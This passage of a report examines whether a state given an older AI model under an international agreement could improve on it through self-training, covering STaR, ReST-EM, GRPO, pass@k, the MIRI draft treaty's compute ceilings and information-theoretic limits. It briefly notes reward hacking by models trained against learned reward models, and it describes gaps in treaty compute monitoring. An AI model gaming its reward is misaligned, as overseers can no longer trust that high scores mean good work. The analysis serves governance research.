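# Limits on bootstrapping capability from a weaker model's own generated data

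## Serving older models, and what going past them would mean

Bootstrapping, also called self-training, means improving a model by training it on data it generated itself. A language model writes many answers to a set of problems, a test filters out the wrong ones, and further training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that remain. The cycle can then repeat with the improved model. This clearly works to some extent, but researchers disagree about how far it can take a model beyond its starting point.

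The limits on bootstrapping matter for diplomacy as well as engineering. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would give states the use of AI systems in return for accepting restrictions on building them. A cautious version would offer only older models, to withhold the most dangerous capabilities. In this section, the recipient is the state or organisation that gets this access, and the served model is the older model it may use. The cautious version works only as long as the recipient cannot use the served model to make a better one. However, everything the served model writes is possible training data, and the recipient can generate an endless supply of it.

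### The bargain

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes in detail what such a package could include. It uses the term "benefit sharing" for efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social benefits. One of the motives it describes is diplomatic. A state with a small AI industry has little reason to sign a safety agreement that could hold back the industry it hopes to build, but it would have more reason if access to AI depended on signing. The paper's model is "Atoms for Peace", the American programme that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to contain the dangerous ones. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which *Sharing the AI Windfall* summarises, is a similar proposal in which a coalition of states, probably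 under American leadership, would regulate AI at home, commit to non-proliferation of high-risk capabilities, and share benefits with members to offset the burden.

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) makes the stronger claim that most states will refuse any binding regime that looks like an attempt by the leading countries to stop others from catching up. Risk obligations and access therefore have to be part of one deal, as they are in Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Stauffacher also warns that much of the Global South thinks the nuclear powers delivered too little of their side of that deal, and that an AI version will convince nobody unless the access is real, funded and early.

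The goals of these packages can conflict. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. But capacity-building means engineers and computers, which a recipient would also need to improve on the served model. Dennis and colleagues see a related problem, which is that sharing technology can narrow the gap between a leading and a lagging state, and the lagging state, now with a chance of winning, may enter a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

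Serving older models is one way to ease that tension, because people have had time to find out what an older model can do, and whoever holds the newer ones keeps a lead. Governments can quickly single out the newest models for restrictions. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both for all users, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). G7 leaders then discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to diplomatic sources cited in Rose, Rinke and Payne's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the US lifted the controls at the end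 of June, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

Nobody abroad had promised anything in return for this arrangement, but it shows why a recipient might want to go past the served model even without hostile intentions. Dennis and colleagues point out that a state that plans around shared benefits and then loses them can end up more vulnerable than if it had never had them.

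### How developers make and use a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to predict how a piece of text continues. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the token (a word or a fragment of one) that actually comes next becomes slightly more probable. The largest known datasets exceed 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning is a later and usually much smaller round of training on chosen material. It can use examples for the model to imitate, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, something scores the attempts, and training makes whatever scored well more probable. All of this later training is called "post-training".

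A computer generates text from a model by sampling. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the computer draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The same question can therefore produce a different answer each time. A complete attempt generated during training is called a rollout. This randomness makes bootstrapping possible, because a model that gets a problem right one time in a hundred will almost certainly write at least one correct solution over several hundred attempts.

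A checker, or verifier, decides whether an attempt is right. It may be an answer key, a program that runs tests, software that verifies mathematical proofs, or another model that judges the attempt. Some checkers, such as proof checkers, make no errors on the property they test and so count as exact checkers. That property may still be narrower than what the user cares about, as when a program passes every test but is useless. A reward environment consists of a set of tasks, a way for the model to act on them, and a checker that scores the result. For programming, it might include several thousand pieces of broken software, a machine on which the model can edit and run them, and the tests that each repair must pass.

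In this report, "base model" means the model before the training under discussion, and gains are measured from that point. Elsewhere, the term often means a model that has had only pretraining. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, are the individual calculations in a training run, and their total is the usual measure of the run's size.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

The most specific rules on this are in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the development of more capable models but let members keep running existing ones. Members could keep and use AI chips under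 supervision, while non-members could not buy them. In a separate post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team calls access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial applications a natural "carrot" for joining.

The draft regulates training runs by size. Runs below 10^22 FLOP are unrestricted. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state must report the run in advance, hand over the code and data for inspection, use only techniques from an approved list, and submit to monitoring. The article also requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site, although the commentary beneath it describes these runs as subject to "reporting but not approval". Runs above 10^24 FLOP are prohibited.

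For a recipient with a served model, the draft's separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on post-training matters more. That is about a thirtieth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025. The draft treats any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, and it defines "training run" broadly enough to include reinforcement learning and repeated self-play. Scher and colleagues want this ceiling because between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many were public. They argue that nobody can prevent people from using those models, but that preventing large modifications is feasible. So they did see the served model as a possible starting point for something better, and they intend the ceiling to limit such improvement.

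The largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities has the power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. By the same arithmetic, it would reach 10^23, the post-training ceiling, in about ten weeks. A recipient that ignored the reporting rule could therefore train up to the ceiling on unmonitored hardware. Whether a run of that size would add much capability has to be judged from the record of large systems.

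The definition also has a gap. It covers processes that optimise a model's parameters, which generating candidate solutions does not do. A recipient might generate its data on chips licensed for running models, keep what the checker approved, and use its training allowance only for training on that data. The draft's definitions leave unclear whether the operations used to generate data count towards the ceiling. Above 10^22 FLOP, the inspectors would at least see the resulting dataset.

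MIRI's limits are far stricter than those in other proposals. Stauffacher wants binding rules only for models trained with 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP that also show capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. Below that threshold, states would be free to act as they choose, and Stauffacher recommends helping them fine-tune open models and pool computing power. Under these terms, a state receiving such help could attempt nearly any self-training run it could afford.

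### Three kinds of access

How a recipient can use the served model's output depends on what the recipient holds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for an American-led alliance, contains two options. Users in member states could reach the model over the internet, or the alliance could transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each state, which would be allowed to fine-tune it and serve it to others. Here the second option needs to be divided further, according to what the hardware can do.

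With hosted access, the recipient sends prompts and gets text back without ever holding the weights. It can store the text, filter it with its own checker, and use what passes as training data. But it cannot train the served model on that data unless the host sells fine-tuning as a service, in which case the host sees every example. Otherwise it has to train another model that it already owns, most likely a weaker one. This is teacher-student training, and only the student improves. Dennis and colleagues observe that producing good synthetic data in quantity takes a powerful AI system, which is one reason why rich developers pull ahead. Hosted access lets a recipient use such a system without owning it, but the host can log requests, cap their number, forbid the training of competing models by contract, and switch the service off.

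A recipient that has the weights, and hardware suited to running them, avoids most of those controls. Only its own chips limit how much it can use the model. It can read the exact probability the model gives to each token, which a host may hide, and it can sample thousands of attempts at one problem and use a checker to select the best. It can't do much to change the weights themselves. Scher and colleagues describe how inspectors could enforce that limit with slow cables between chips, which would allow the recipient to run a model but not train one, because training with 2025 methods needs far faster connections. Self-training makes this limit somewhat less effective, because much of the work is sampling, and an inspector can't tell sampling for training data from ordinary permitted use. Someone could also carry the resulting text out on a disk and use it to train a model elsewhere.

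A recipient can train the model repeatedly on its own output only if it has the weights and training hardware. It samples from the served model, checks the results, updates the weights, and then samples from the updated model, as many times as it likes. This training can still be supervised. Dennis and colleagues mention cloud providers classifying their customers' workloads to catch risky training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses limits on which models a chip may run. Under those limits, a recipient might train a better model but be unable to run it on monitored hardware.

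Open weights complicate the scheme. Stauffacher notes that China publishes the weights of several of its leading models, which anyone can download. A recipient with chips can use them to reach the second or third position, whatever an agreement grants it. If a public model is better than the served one, the recipient can go past the served model simply by using the public one. The question of going past the served model matters where that model is at least as good as anything the recipient could download, or where the agreement has stopped further releases.

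### Three senses of "past"

A recipient can surpass the served model in more than one way, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

The most modest way to go past the served model is to be more accurate on a single attempt. If the served model solves a certain problem 30 times in 100 and its trained successor solves it 90 times, the served model could also have solved it with a few more tries, so in a sense the successor can do nothing new. But in long tasks where every step must go right, higher reliability can determine whether a model is useful. In a 50-step task, a model that succeeds on 90% of steps completes about one task in 200, while a model that succeeds on 99% completes about six in ten.

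In a more demanding sense, the new model goes past the served model if it solves problems on which the served model fails at any number of attempts the recipient can practically run. The practical limit is needed because sampling gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so a success rate of exactly zero is rare. At a success rate of one in a hundred, 299 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one solution. At one in a million, it takes about three million attempts for the same chance. The first is practical for most tasks, but the second may be infeasible if each attempt takes an hour. This sense is closest to what a cautious government fears, because the recipient would gain a capability that, for practical purposes, was not in the package.

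Training in one field may also improve the recipient's model in others. A recipient will train where answers are easy to check, mostly in mathematics and programming. Stauffacher lists the extreme risks as loss of control over advanced systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Cyber attacks are close to programming, and a computer can test whether one works. Testing a biological claim takes a laboratory experiment, which is slow and expensive, so self-training on code would raise the biological risk mainly if the skill carried over to biology.

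### Counting attempts

Researchers separate the first two senses with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k independent attempts. For a single problem the formula is short. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and for a set of problems one takes the average.

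In an example with two problems, the base model solves the first with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.01. After training, it solves the first with probability 0.9 and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| 8 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

Training almost triples the score on a single attempt. The base model draws level by the eighth attempt and is far ahead by the 256th, when it is sure to have solved the first problem and has a 92% chance of having solved the second. The trained model never solves the second problem, however many attempts it gets. An evaluation with one attempt per problem would show a large improvement, but the trained model has gone past the base model only in the first sense and has fallen behind it in the second.

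Whether a recipient should prefer the base model or the trained model depends on the checker. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k answers is correct, whether or not the recipient can identify it. With an exact checker, the recipient can find the correct answers and achieve the base model's 96%. Without one, the recipient has 256 answers to the second problem, two or three of them correct, and no way to tell which. It would do better with a single answer from the trained model.

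*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the main compute thresholds in AI regulation apply to training and ignore the compute used to run a model, although repeated sampling and longer reasoning can make up for a great deal of training. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in a model that gets many attempts. If a government tests an older model with one attempt per problem and finds it harmless, a recipient with chips and a good checker will be able to get more out of the model than the test showed, even without self-training.

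Testing a model with many attempts helps, but it can't rule out a low success rate. A model that fails 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of a little over 1%, since a model with that rate would produce such a run about one time in twenty. That rate is plenty for a self-training loop to work with. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* states more generally that nobody can yet put an upper bound on a model's capabilities, even with tests that include fine-tuning. Whoever hands over a served model therefore cannot infer from its test scores what a determined recipient will get out of it, and has to rely on what is known about the training methods.

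## How models are trained on their own checked output

Methods for training a model on its own checked output all repeat the same cycle of attempting, checking and training. They differ mainly in how they generate attempts and what they do with failures.

The word "self" in self-training can mislead, because much of what the model learns may come from an outside checker. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), defines self-improvement as a loop that runs without continuous human supervision, and it explicitly allows outside verifiers, reward models and even teacher models in that loop. This matters to a recipient because an agreement that grants the use of a served model may not provide the problems and checkers needed to improve it.

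### Expert iteration

Expert iteration comes from research on board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) used it to train a neural network to play Hex, a game in which each of two players tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with stones. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to every legal move without looking ahead to later moves. Researchers call such a rule for choosing actions a policy, and they use the same word for a language model in training.

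A tree search looks ahead from the current position by playing out many possible continuations, recording who wins, and spending more of its remaining effort on the moves that have been winning. The policy's probabilities determine which moves the search examines first. Training then adjusts the policy to imitate the moves that came out best, and the improved policy guides the next search. The same amount of searching then covers more of the important lines of play, so the next set of training targets is better too.

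A search guided by a policy can find better moves than the policy itself because the rules of the game provide extra information. Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 10%, although B is stronger. The program follows both moves through several hundred games, and the rules determine who won each one. If B wins 80% of its games and A wins 45%, B becomes the training target even though the policy preferred A. The win condition is an exact checker, and because the program knows the legal moves, it can generate as many games as it has time for.

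In Hex, a search guided by the trained policy won 97% of its games against a plain search. Although the final program trained on no human games, it won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, an earlier champion Hex program. DeepMind's AlphaZero later applied the same principle on a much larger scale.

Tree search is harder to apply to language models. A Hex position has at most a few hundred legal moves, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and there is usually no rule for judging whether a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. Most methods for language models therefore skip the tree search and sample complete solutions, then use a checker to select the correct ones. The "expert" in these methods is the model itself, given several attempts and a checker.

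### STaR: rationales that reach the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied the loop to written reasoning. The name is short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". They started with GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, a large set of questions with known answers, and a handful of worked examples, each with a rationale (the written reasoning that leads to an answer). One round has four steps:

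1. The model receives the worked examples followed by a new question, and writes a rationale and an answer.
2. A program compares the answer with the answer key and discards the rationale if the two differ. Nothing checks the reasoning itself.
3. Where the model failed, it receives the question again with the correct answer marked as a hint, and writes a rationale for that answer. Zelikman and colleagues call this "rationalization". If the new rationale ends in the right answer, it joins the training set without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided.
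4. Fine-tuning on the collected rationales produces the model for the next round. Training restarts from the original GPT-J each time, to limit overfitting, which means learning the training examples so closely that performance on new ones suffers.

The third step exists because the filter provides no training signal on problems the model gets wrong. Without hints, the model stops improving once it stops solving new training problems.

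The first test was adding two numbers of up to five digits. With worked examples but no training, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. After 16 rounds of STaR, it got 89.5% of sums right across all lengths, while a GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums without rationales reached 76.3%. Without hints, the model generally did poorly on sums of a given length until it did well on sums one digit shorter. It could learn several lengths at once with hints, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose to 32% after one round.

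The next test, CommonsenseQA, has five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday life. GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted with worked rationales and 60.0% when fine-tuned to give answers directly. STaR raised its accuracy to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger.

The gains were smaller on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.7%. These accuracies are now only of historical interest, but the experiment shows how much of a problem set can go unused. The final GSM8K model trained on rationales for only 28.7% of the 7,473 training problems, leaving more than 5,300 unused. Hints added rationales for only another 0.5% of the training set.

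Zelikman and colleagues also report that the method fails under two conditions. The first is a starting model that does no better than chance. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, couldn't improve even on arithmetic because it produced too few correct rationales to learn from. The second is a high rate of lucky guesses, which an answer key filters out much better for some kinds of question than for others. Suppose a model reasons correctly through 20% of questions and guesses on the rest. With two options, half of the guesses pass the filter, so 60% of the questions yield a "correct" rationale and two thirds of those rationales are guesses. With five options, guesses make up 44% of what passes. On a sum with a five-digit answer, almost no guesses pass.

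### Filtered sampling and ReST-EM

STaR generated one rationale per question, always taking the model's most probable next token. A simpler alternative, called rejection sampling, is to draw many random solutions and keep the correct ones. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a repeated procedure called ReST-EM. "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when some of the data is hidden. Here the hidden data is the correct solution.

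For a problem x, let p(y | x) be the probability that the model writes solution y, and let r(x, y) be 1 if the checker accepts y and 0 if it doesn't. Singh and colleagues want to raise the log-probability of a correct result. They do so through a quantity that can never exceed it:

log Pr(correct | x) ≥ E_q[log Pr(correct | x, y)] − KL(q ‖ p)

Here q is any distribution over solutions, E_q is the average over solutions drawn from q, and KL(q ‖ p) measures how far q is from the model's own distribution. The method raises the right-hand side in two alternating steps.

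The expectation step holds the model fixed and chooses the best q, which is

q(y | x) ∝ r(x, y) · p(y | x)

The distribution q is the model's own distribution with the wrong solutions removed and the rest scaled up to total 100%. One can draw from q by sampling from the model and discarding the wrong solutions. The maximisation step holds q fixed and moves the model towards it, which amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining solutions.

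Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct route 6% of the time and by another 2% of the time, and fails otherwise. After the expectation step, q gives the first route 75% and the second 25%. A model that matched q perfectly would go from solving the problem 8% of the time to solving it 100% of the time in one round. However, the routes would keep their three-to-one ratio, and a third route that the model never wrote would still have no probability. Further rounds can help because real training doesn't match q perfectly and the goal is to perform well on new problems.

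Singh and colleagues tested this with Google's PaLM 2 models on two sets of problems. MATH has 7,500 training problems from mathematics competitions, and a program checks the model's answers against known ones. The introductory part of APPS has 2,342 programming problems with test cases. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to every MATH problem or 64 to every APPS problem. The training set included at most 10 correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems wouldn't dominate it. As in STaR, each round of fine-tuning started from the base model.

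On MATH, the largest PaLM 2 model gained 6.34 percentage points in accuracy on unseen problems. Most of the gain came in the first round, and the second and third rounds raised the score to 41% and then 41.9%. On APPS, nearly all of the gain came in the first round, and a second round lowered accuracy on new problems. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising throughout, which suggests overfitting. Singh and colleagues suspect that APPS suffered more because it has fewer problems.

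They also tested whether repetition was necessary by running a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. This scored 40.3%, so resampling from the improved model gained only about 1.6 points over collecting more data from the original. In this experiment, there was no sign that the gains from repeated rounds would keep compounding for long.

Singh and colleagues had correct solutions to only about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH problems. Random sampling with much stronger models had got further than STaR did on GSM8K, but a third of the MATH problems still contributed nothing. Zelikman and colleagues had found random sampling counterproductive because it produced more correct answers with faulty reasoning. The strength of the models may explain the difference, since a weak model's correct answers are more likely to be lucky.

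### Reinforcement learning with group-relative rewards

Reinforcement learning can make failed outputs less likely, whereas filtered sampling only discards them. When the reward comes from an automatic check of the answer, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common way to turn those rewards into weight changes is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

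For each problem, the model writes a group of G attempts, which receive rewards r_1 to r_G. Each attempt then gets an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes every token of an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a group of eight gives these values:

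| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large push, as does a rare failure. But when all eight attempts fail, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group provides no information about how to change the weights. The same happens when all eight succeed. (The standard deviation is also zero in these cases, so programs add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

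The full method also limits how far the weights can move. It caps the relative change in a token's probability in a single update, and uses a KL penalty to pull the model back towards a reference copy. The cap restricts rare tokens most. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of a 20% cap. A token with a probability of 1% can then rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% is effectively unconstrained. The DAPO team raised the upper cap to 28% and dropped the KL penalty.

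GRPO originally used a learned reward model, a neural network that can be wrong. For mathematics, programming and logic, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) replaced it with rules that match final answers and run test cases. DeepSeek did this because it had found learned reward models prone to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to produce outputs that score well without being good.

DeepSeekMath compares GRPO with filtered sampling on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Filtered sampling from the current model worked about as well early in training as using a fixed set of samples from the starting model, but was clearly better later. GRPO did better still, which the paper attributes to varying how strongly each answer is reinforced and to penalising wrong answers.

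The original results conflict on pass@k, however. In DeepSeekMath, reinforcement learning made the majority answer among k attempts more accurate but did not raise pass@k. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM raised pass@k at every k they tested, usually most at k = 1. But they measured gains over a pretrained model, whereas DeepSeek had already fine-tuned its model on worked solutions to the questions it then used for reinforcement learning. That fine-tuning may have left less to gain, so the two results don't settle whether these methods can add new abilities.

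### One round by hand

Suppose a recipient has 1,000 problems and a checker that makes no errors, and the model writes eight attempts at each problem. The problems fall into five groups by how often a single attempt succeeds. For a success rate p, the chance that all eight attempts fail is (1 − p)^8, and the chance that all eight succeed is p^8. The average outcome is:

| Success rate per attempt | Problems | All 8 correct | Mixed results | All 8 wrong |
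|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 133 | 67 | 0 |
| 50% | 300 | 1 | 298 | 1 |
| 10% | 200 | 0 | 114 | 86 |
| 1% | 200 | 0 | 15 | 185 |
| One in a million | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 134 | 494 | 372 |

Filtered sampling keeps all of the roughly 2,900 correct attempts, which cover 628 problems, but 94% of them come from the two easiest groups. The 200 problems with a 1% success rate supply only 16 correct solutions in total. With a limit of four solutions per problem, the two groups with success rates of 1% to 10% would make up about 9% of the training set instead of 6%. Singh and colleagues limited the number of solutions per problem for this purpose.

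GRPO gets a training signal only from the 494 problems with mixed results. The other 506 account for just over half of the 8,000 attempts. The missing signal matters little for the 134 problems that the model always solved, but the 372 that it never solved include most of the problems from which it had the most to learn.

Many of these will be solved in later rounds. Even if training on the other problems didn't help, about 110 of the 200 problems with a 1% success rate would have produced at least one success after ten rounds, and about 182 after thirty. The 100 problems in the last group get 800 attempts per round between them but would produce a success only about once in 1,250 rounds, so in practice they never enter the training set.

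### Problems that are never solved

The prompt, as well as the model's weights, affects whether a problem belongs in that last group. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports on a model with about a billion parameters that solved only 0.08% of GSM8K problems with one prompt. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer, so reinforcement learning has almost nothing to learn from. Adding three worked examples to the prompt, without changing the weights, raised the success rate to 18.3%, and 80% of groups then gave a training signal. Someone who tried only the first prompt might have concluded that the model could not bootstrap on these problems.

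Eight failed attempts are also weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on 1,023 MATH problems, with eight attempts per problem, and repeated the training five times. They gave the model 128 attempts at each of 218 hard problems that had earned no reward in at least one run. It solved 116 of them at least once, and might have solved some of the other 102 with more attempts.

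An occasional success doesn't guarantee fast learning, though. Chakma and colleagues also re-examined hard problems that earlier researchers had labelled "unlearnable" because models sometimes earned rewards on them yet barely improved. Models did improve on these problems, but only about a third as fast as on those labelled "learnable". The reason is still unclear.

The most common remedy saves computing time but doesn't help the model solve the hardest problems. DAPO's system discards every group in which the attempts all succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed groups. Adding this step to its other changes raised the score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) offers weaker evidence that wasted groups matter. It reports that versions of a model that failed every attempt on more problems also performed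 worse overall, but weaker models fail more often anyway, so the correlation is little evidence that wasted groups are the cause. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO's approach also biases training towards problems of middling difficulty.

Reinforce-Ada instead makes more attempts at harder problems. This can make problems with a 1% success rate usable for training, but it is impractical for those with a one-in-a-million rate, which would still need about a million attempts each. Other researchers have tried to extract a signal from groups in which every attempt fails, for example from how uncertain the model was at each token. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several such methods and describes finding a principled signal that needs no extra outside computation as an open challenge.

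STaR's hints are a more direct remedy, but they require the correct answer and a model that can connect it to the question. They helped a lot with addition but hardly at all with GSM8K.

The remaining possibility is that training on easier problems makes the harder ones solvable. In STaR's arithmetic runs without hints, for example, the model began to succeed at longer sums only after it had learned shorter ones. If training on the rest of the set raised the last group's success rate from one in a million to one in a hundred, ordinary sampling could then find correct solutions to train on. Addition suits this unusually well because each extra digit repeats the same procedure. A recipient's chances of becoming much more capable than the served model therefore depend partly on whether its problems form a series of small enough steps.

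### What each method needs from outside

Which of these methods a recipient can use depends on its access to the model. STaR and ReST-EM separate sampling from training, so a recipient with hosted access, or with the weights but no training hardware, can generate samples and seek a way to train elsewhere. Singh and colleagues used PaLM 2 models that Google offered through public interfaces, which suggests that a fine-tuning service could support the whole loop. However, they worked at Google DeepMind, and an ordinary customer might have had less freedom.

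GRPO is harder to divide in this way because it needs new attempts from the model as its weights change. A recipient would need the weights and training hardware, or a host willing to run reinforcement learning for it. Judging by DeepSeekMath's comparison, a recipient that could train only on a fixed set of the served model's text would probably get much of the early gain but miss the later gain.

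Whatever the type of access, someone has to prepare the problems and make them checkable. This takes some work even in mathematics. The DAPO team collected about 17,000 problems from the web and competition sites, then had a language model rewrite questions so that every answer was a whole number, because programs often misread fractions and formulas. The table lists what each method, in its original or typical form, took from outside.

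| Method | Problems | Answers | Checker | Search rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration in Hex | The starting position; play generates the rest | None | The win condition, which is exact | Legal moves and a program to play them out |
| STaR | Thousands of questions | One per question, also used for hints, plus a few worked rationales | Match with the answer key; lucky guesses pass | None |
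| Rejection sampling and ReST-EM | 7,500 in mathematics, 2,342 in programming | Final answers in mathematics; worked examples for the prompt | Answer match or test cases | None |
| RLVR with GRPO | About 17,000 in DAPO | Final answers in mathematics | Answer match or test cases, run on every attempt | None |

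## Theory: what a model can gain from its own output

The strongest argument against bootstrapping is that everything a model writes comes from its weights and random numbers, and the random numbers contain no information about the world. The model's text therefore contains no more information about the world than its weights do, and neither does a new model trained only on that text.

### The data processing inequality

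This argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information. The mutual information I(X; Z) is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about X. If X is a fair coin toss, I(X; Z) is 1 bit when Z is a reliable report of the result and zero when Z is the toss of a different coin.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the theorem to self-training. Let X stand for whatever makes answers to a task right or wrong, Z_t for the model's weights after t rounds, and D_t for the text that the model then writes. In a closed loop, where every solution, score and label comes from the model being trained, each item depends only on the one before it:

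X → Z_t → D_t → Z_{t+1}

The inequality then gives

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t)

The proof expands the information that the text D and the new weights Z together carry about X in two ways. It equals I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D), and it also equals I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z). Training used only D, so Z adds nothing about X once D is known, and I(X; Z | D) is zero. Since I(X; D | Z) can't be negative, I(X; Z) can't exceed I(X; D). The same reasoning applies to the step from weights to text.

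The theorem is proven, but it assumes that no information about X enters the loop from outside. An answer key, a test suite, or a person choosing the best of several training runs supplies such information. STaR, ReST-EM and DeepSeek's version of GRPO each relied on at least one of these, so the inequality in this form doesn't apply to them.

The inequality also measures information as an observer with unlimited computing power would, which is very different from measuring accuracy. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, point out that a mathematical question with a unique answer already fixes that answer. In information-theoretic notation, H(answer | question) = 0, so training has no missing information to add. A model that fails on the question lacks the ability to work out the answer. By contrast, a question about who won an election held after the training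 data ended does not fix its answer, and the model cannot supply it by reasoning with its old weights. The inequality is therefore a serious obstacle for questions about unrecorded facts but hardly one for mathematics.

Li and colleagues go further and predict that a closed loop will degrade. The inequality alone doesn't imply this, since it allows information to stay constant, so they derive the decline from finite samples and imperfect training. In an example from their own work, they repeatedly trained a judge model on its own earlier judgments of other models' responses, without any outside standard. It rejected more responses each round, although the responses never changed.

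Accuracy can still rise before it falls. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a run in which a model trained on its own problems, with its own majority answers as labels. Its accuracy peaked in round 4 of 15. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) is sceptical of self-improvement but accepts that computation can increase how much of a fixed stock of information is accessible.

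### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) base a theory of self-improvement on the observation that models are often better at recognising good responses than at writing them. Training can narrow this gap by making a model more likely to write the responses it already rates highly, a process they call sharpening.

The rating is a self-reward, r_self(y | x), computed from the base model alone. Huang and colleagues mostly study the simplest version, the logarithm of the base model's probability for the whole response y given prompt x. A model may need training to produce its own most probable response because ordinary sampling often misses it. Suppose 60% of a model's responses to a question begin with "Since" and then split evenly among ten continuations, at 6% each. The other 40% begin with "Let", and one of these has a probability of 36%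 overall. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, begins with "Since" and ends up with a 6% response. Finding the most probable response is computationally intractable in the worst case, while computing the probability of a given response is easy.

One way to sharpen is best-of-N training. The model writes N responses to each prompt, a program keeps the one with the highest self-reward, and fine-tuning trains the model on those. The other way is reinforcement learning, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. The policy that strikes the best balance is

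π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(r_self(y | x) / β)

When a model is trained with its own log-probability as the reward and a KL penalty of weight β that keeps it close to the base model, the optimal output distribution is the base model's probabilities raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled to sum to 1. If the base model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, then β = 1 changes them to about 66%, 24% and 11%, and β = 0.1 gives the first answer 99.6%. Accuracy improves greatly if the first answer is right. If the second is right, accuracy falls from 30% to 24% with β = 1 and to under 1% with β = 0.1.

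The method also has to find the top-rated response before it can train on it. Huang and colleagues measure the difficulty with a coverage coefficient:

C_cov = average over prompts of 1 / π_base(y* | x)

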